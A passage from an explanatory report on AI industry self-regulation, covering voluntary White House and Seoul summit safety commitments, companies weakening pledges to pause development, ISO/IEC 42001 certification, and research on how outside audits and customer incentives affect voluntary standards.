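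A low score may mean that a company kept its promise without saying so, especially on security, where publishing details could help thieves. The study attributes much of this uncertainty to the commitments' vague wording and the fact that nobody was assigned to check them. It gives only one set of scores, so it cannot show which practices companies dropped after Trump took office. Venkatasubramanian, the former White House official, had told IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause safety measures.

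The promises companies made in May 2024 are better evidence of change. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. By late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. But according to the Future of Life Institute, four of the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. Pausing would probably have cost them far more than publishing a document.

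Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that Trump's September 2026 accord with the industry is voluntary too. Unless somebody monitors it, outsiders will have the same trouble telling which promises the companies keep.

### Paperwork and conduct

A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate and still sell a dangerous product. The auditor checks whether the company has a process for finding and handling risks, but does not set a limit on how dangerous a model can be. Amazon's certificate covers services including Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers. It shows that Amazon manages Bedrock according to the standard, but does not cover how the developers trained their models.

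Research on pollution suggests that outside audits make standards more effective. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary program that the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster. Its members improved environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies, which the researchers attributed to the lack of penalties for members that did nothing. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits, at about 3,000 American facilities. Certified facilities reduced emissions faster than uncertified ones, even after allowing for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

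By that comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 should do more than the White House commitments. But pollution is easier to measure than the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so an AI auditor has less to check a company's claims against.

The more basic problem is that customers mainly want terms that protect themselves. A hospital buying software that writes up patient visits wants accurate notes, private records and somebody to pay if the software fails. It gains almost nothing from a test of whether the underlying model could help design a virus, and it would have to pay part of the cost. Most of the federal purchasing terms that survived in 2025 likewise protected the agency buying the software.

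Customers ask for protection against harm to others when they would have to pay for that harm. An employer can be liable if its hiring software discriminates, so it has a reason to demand tests for bias. Hugging Face, by contrast, was not a party to OpenAI's contracts with its business customers and probably could not have enforced any safety terms in them after the July break-in. Insurers' standards come closer to protecting third parties, because an insurer may have to pay when its client injures them.
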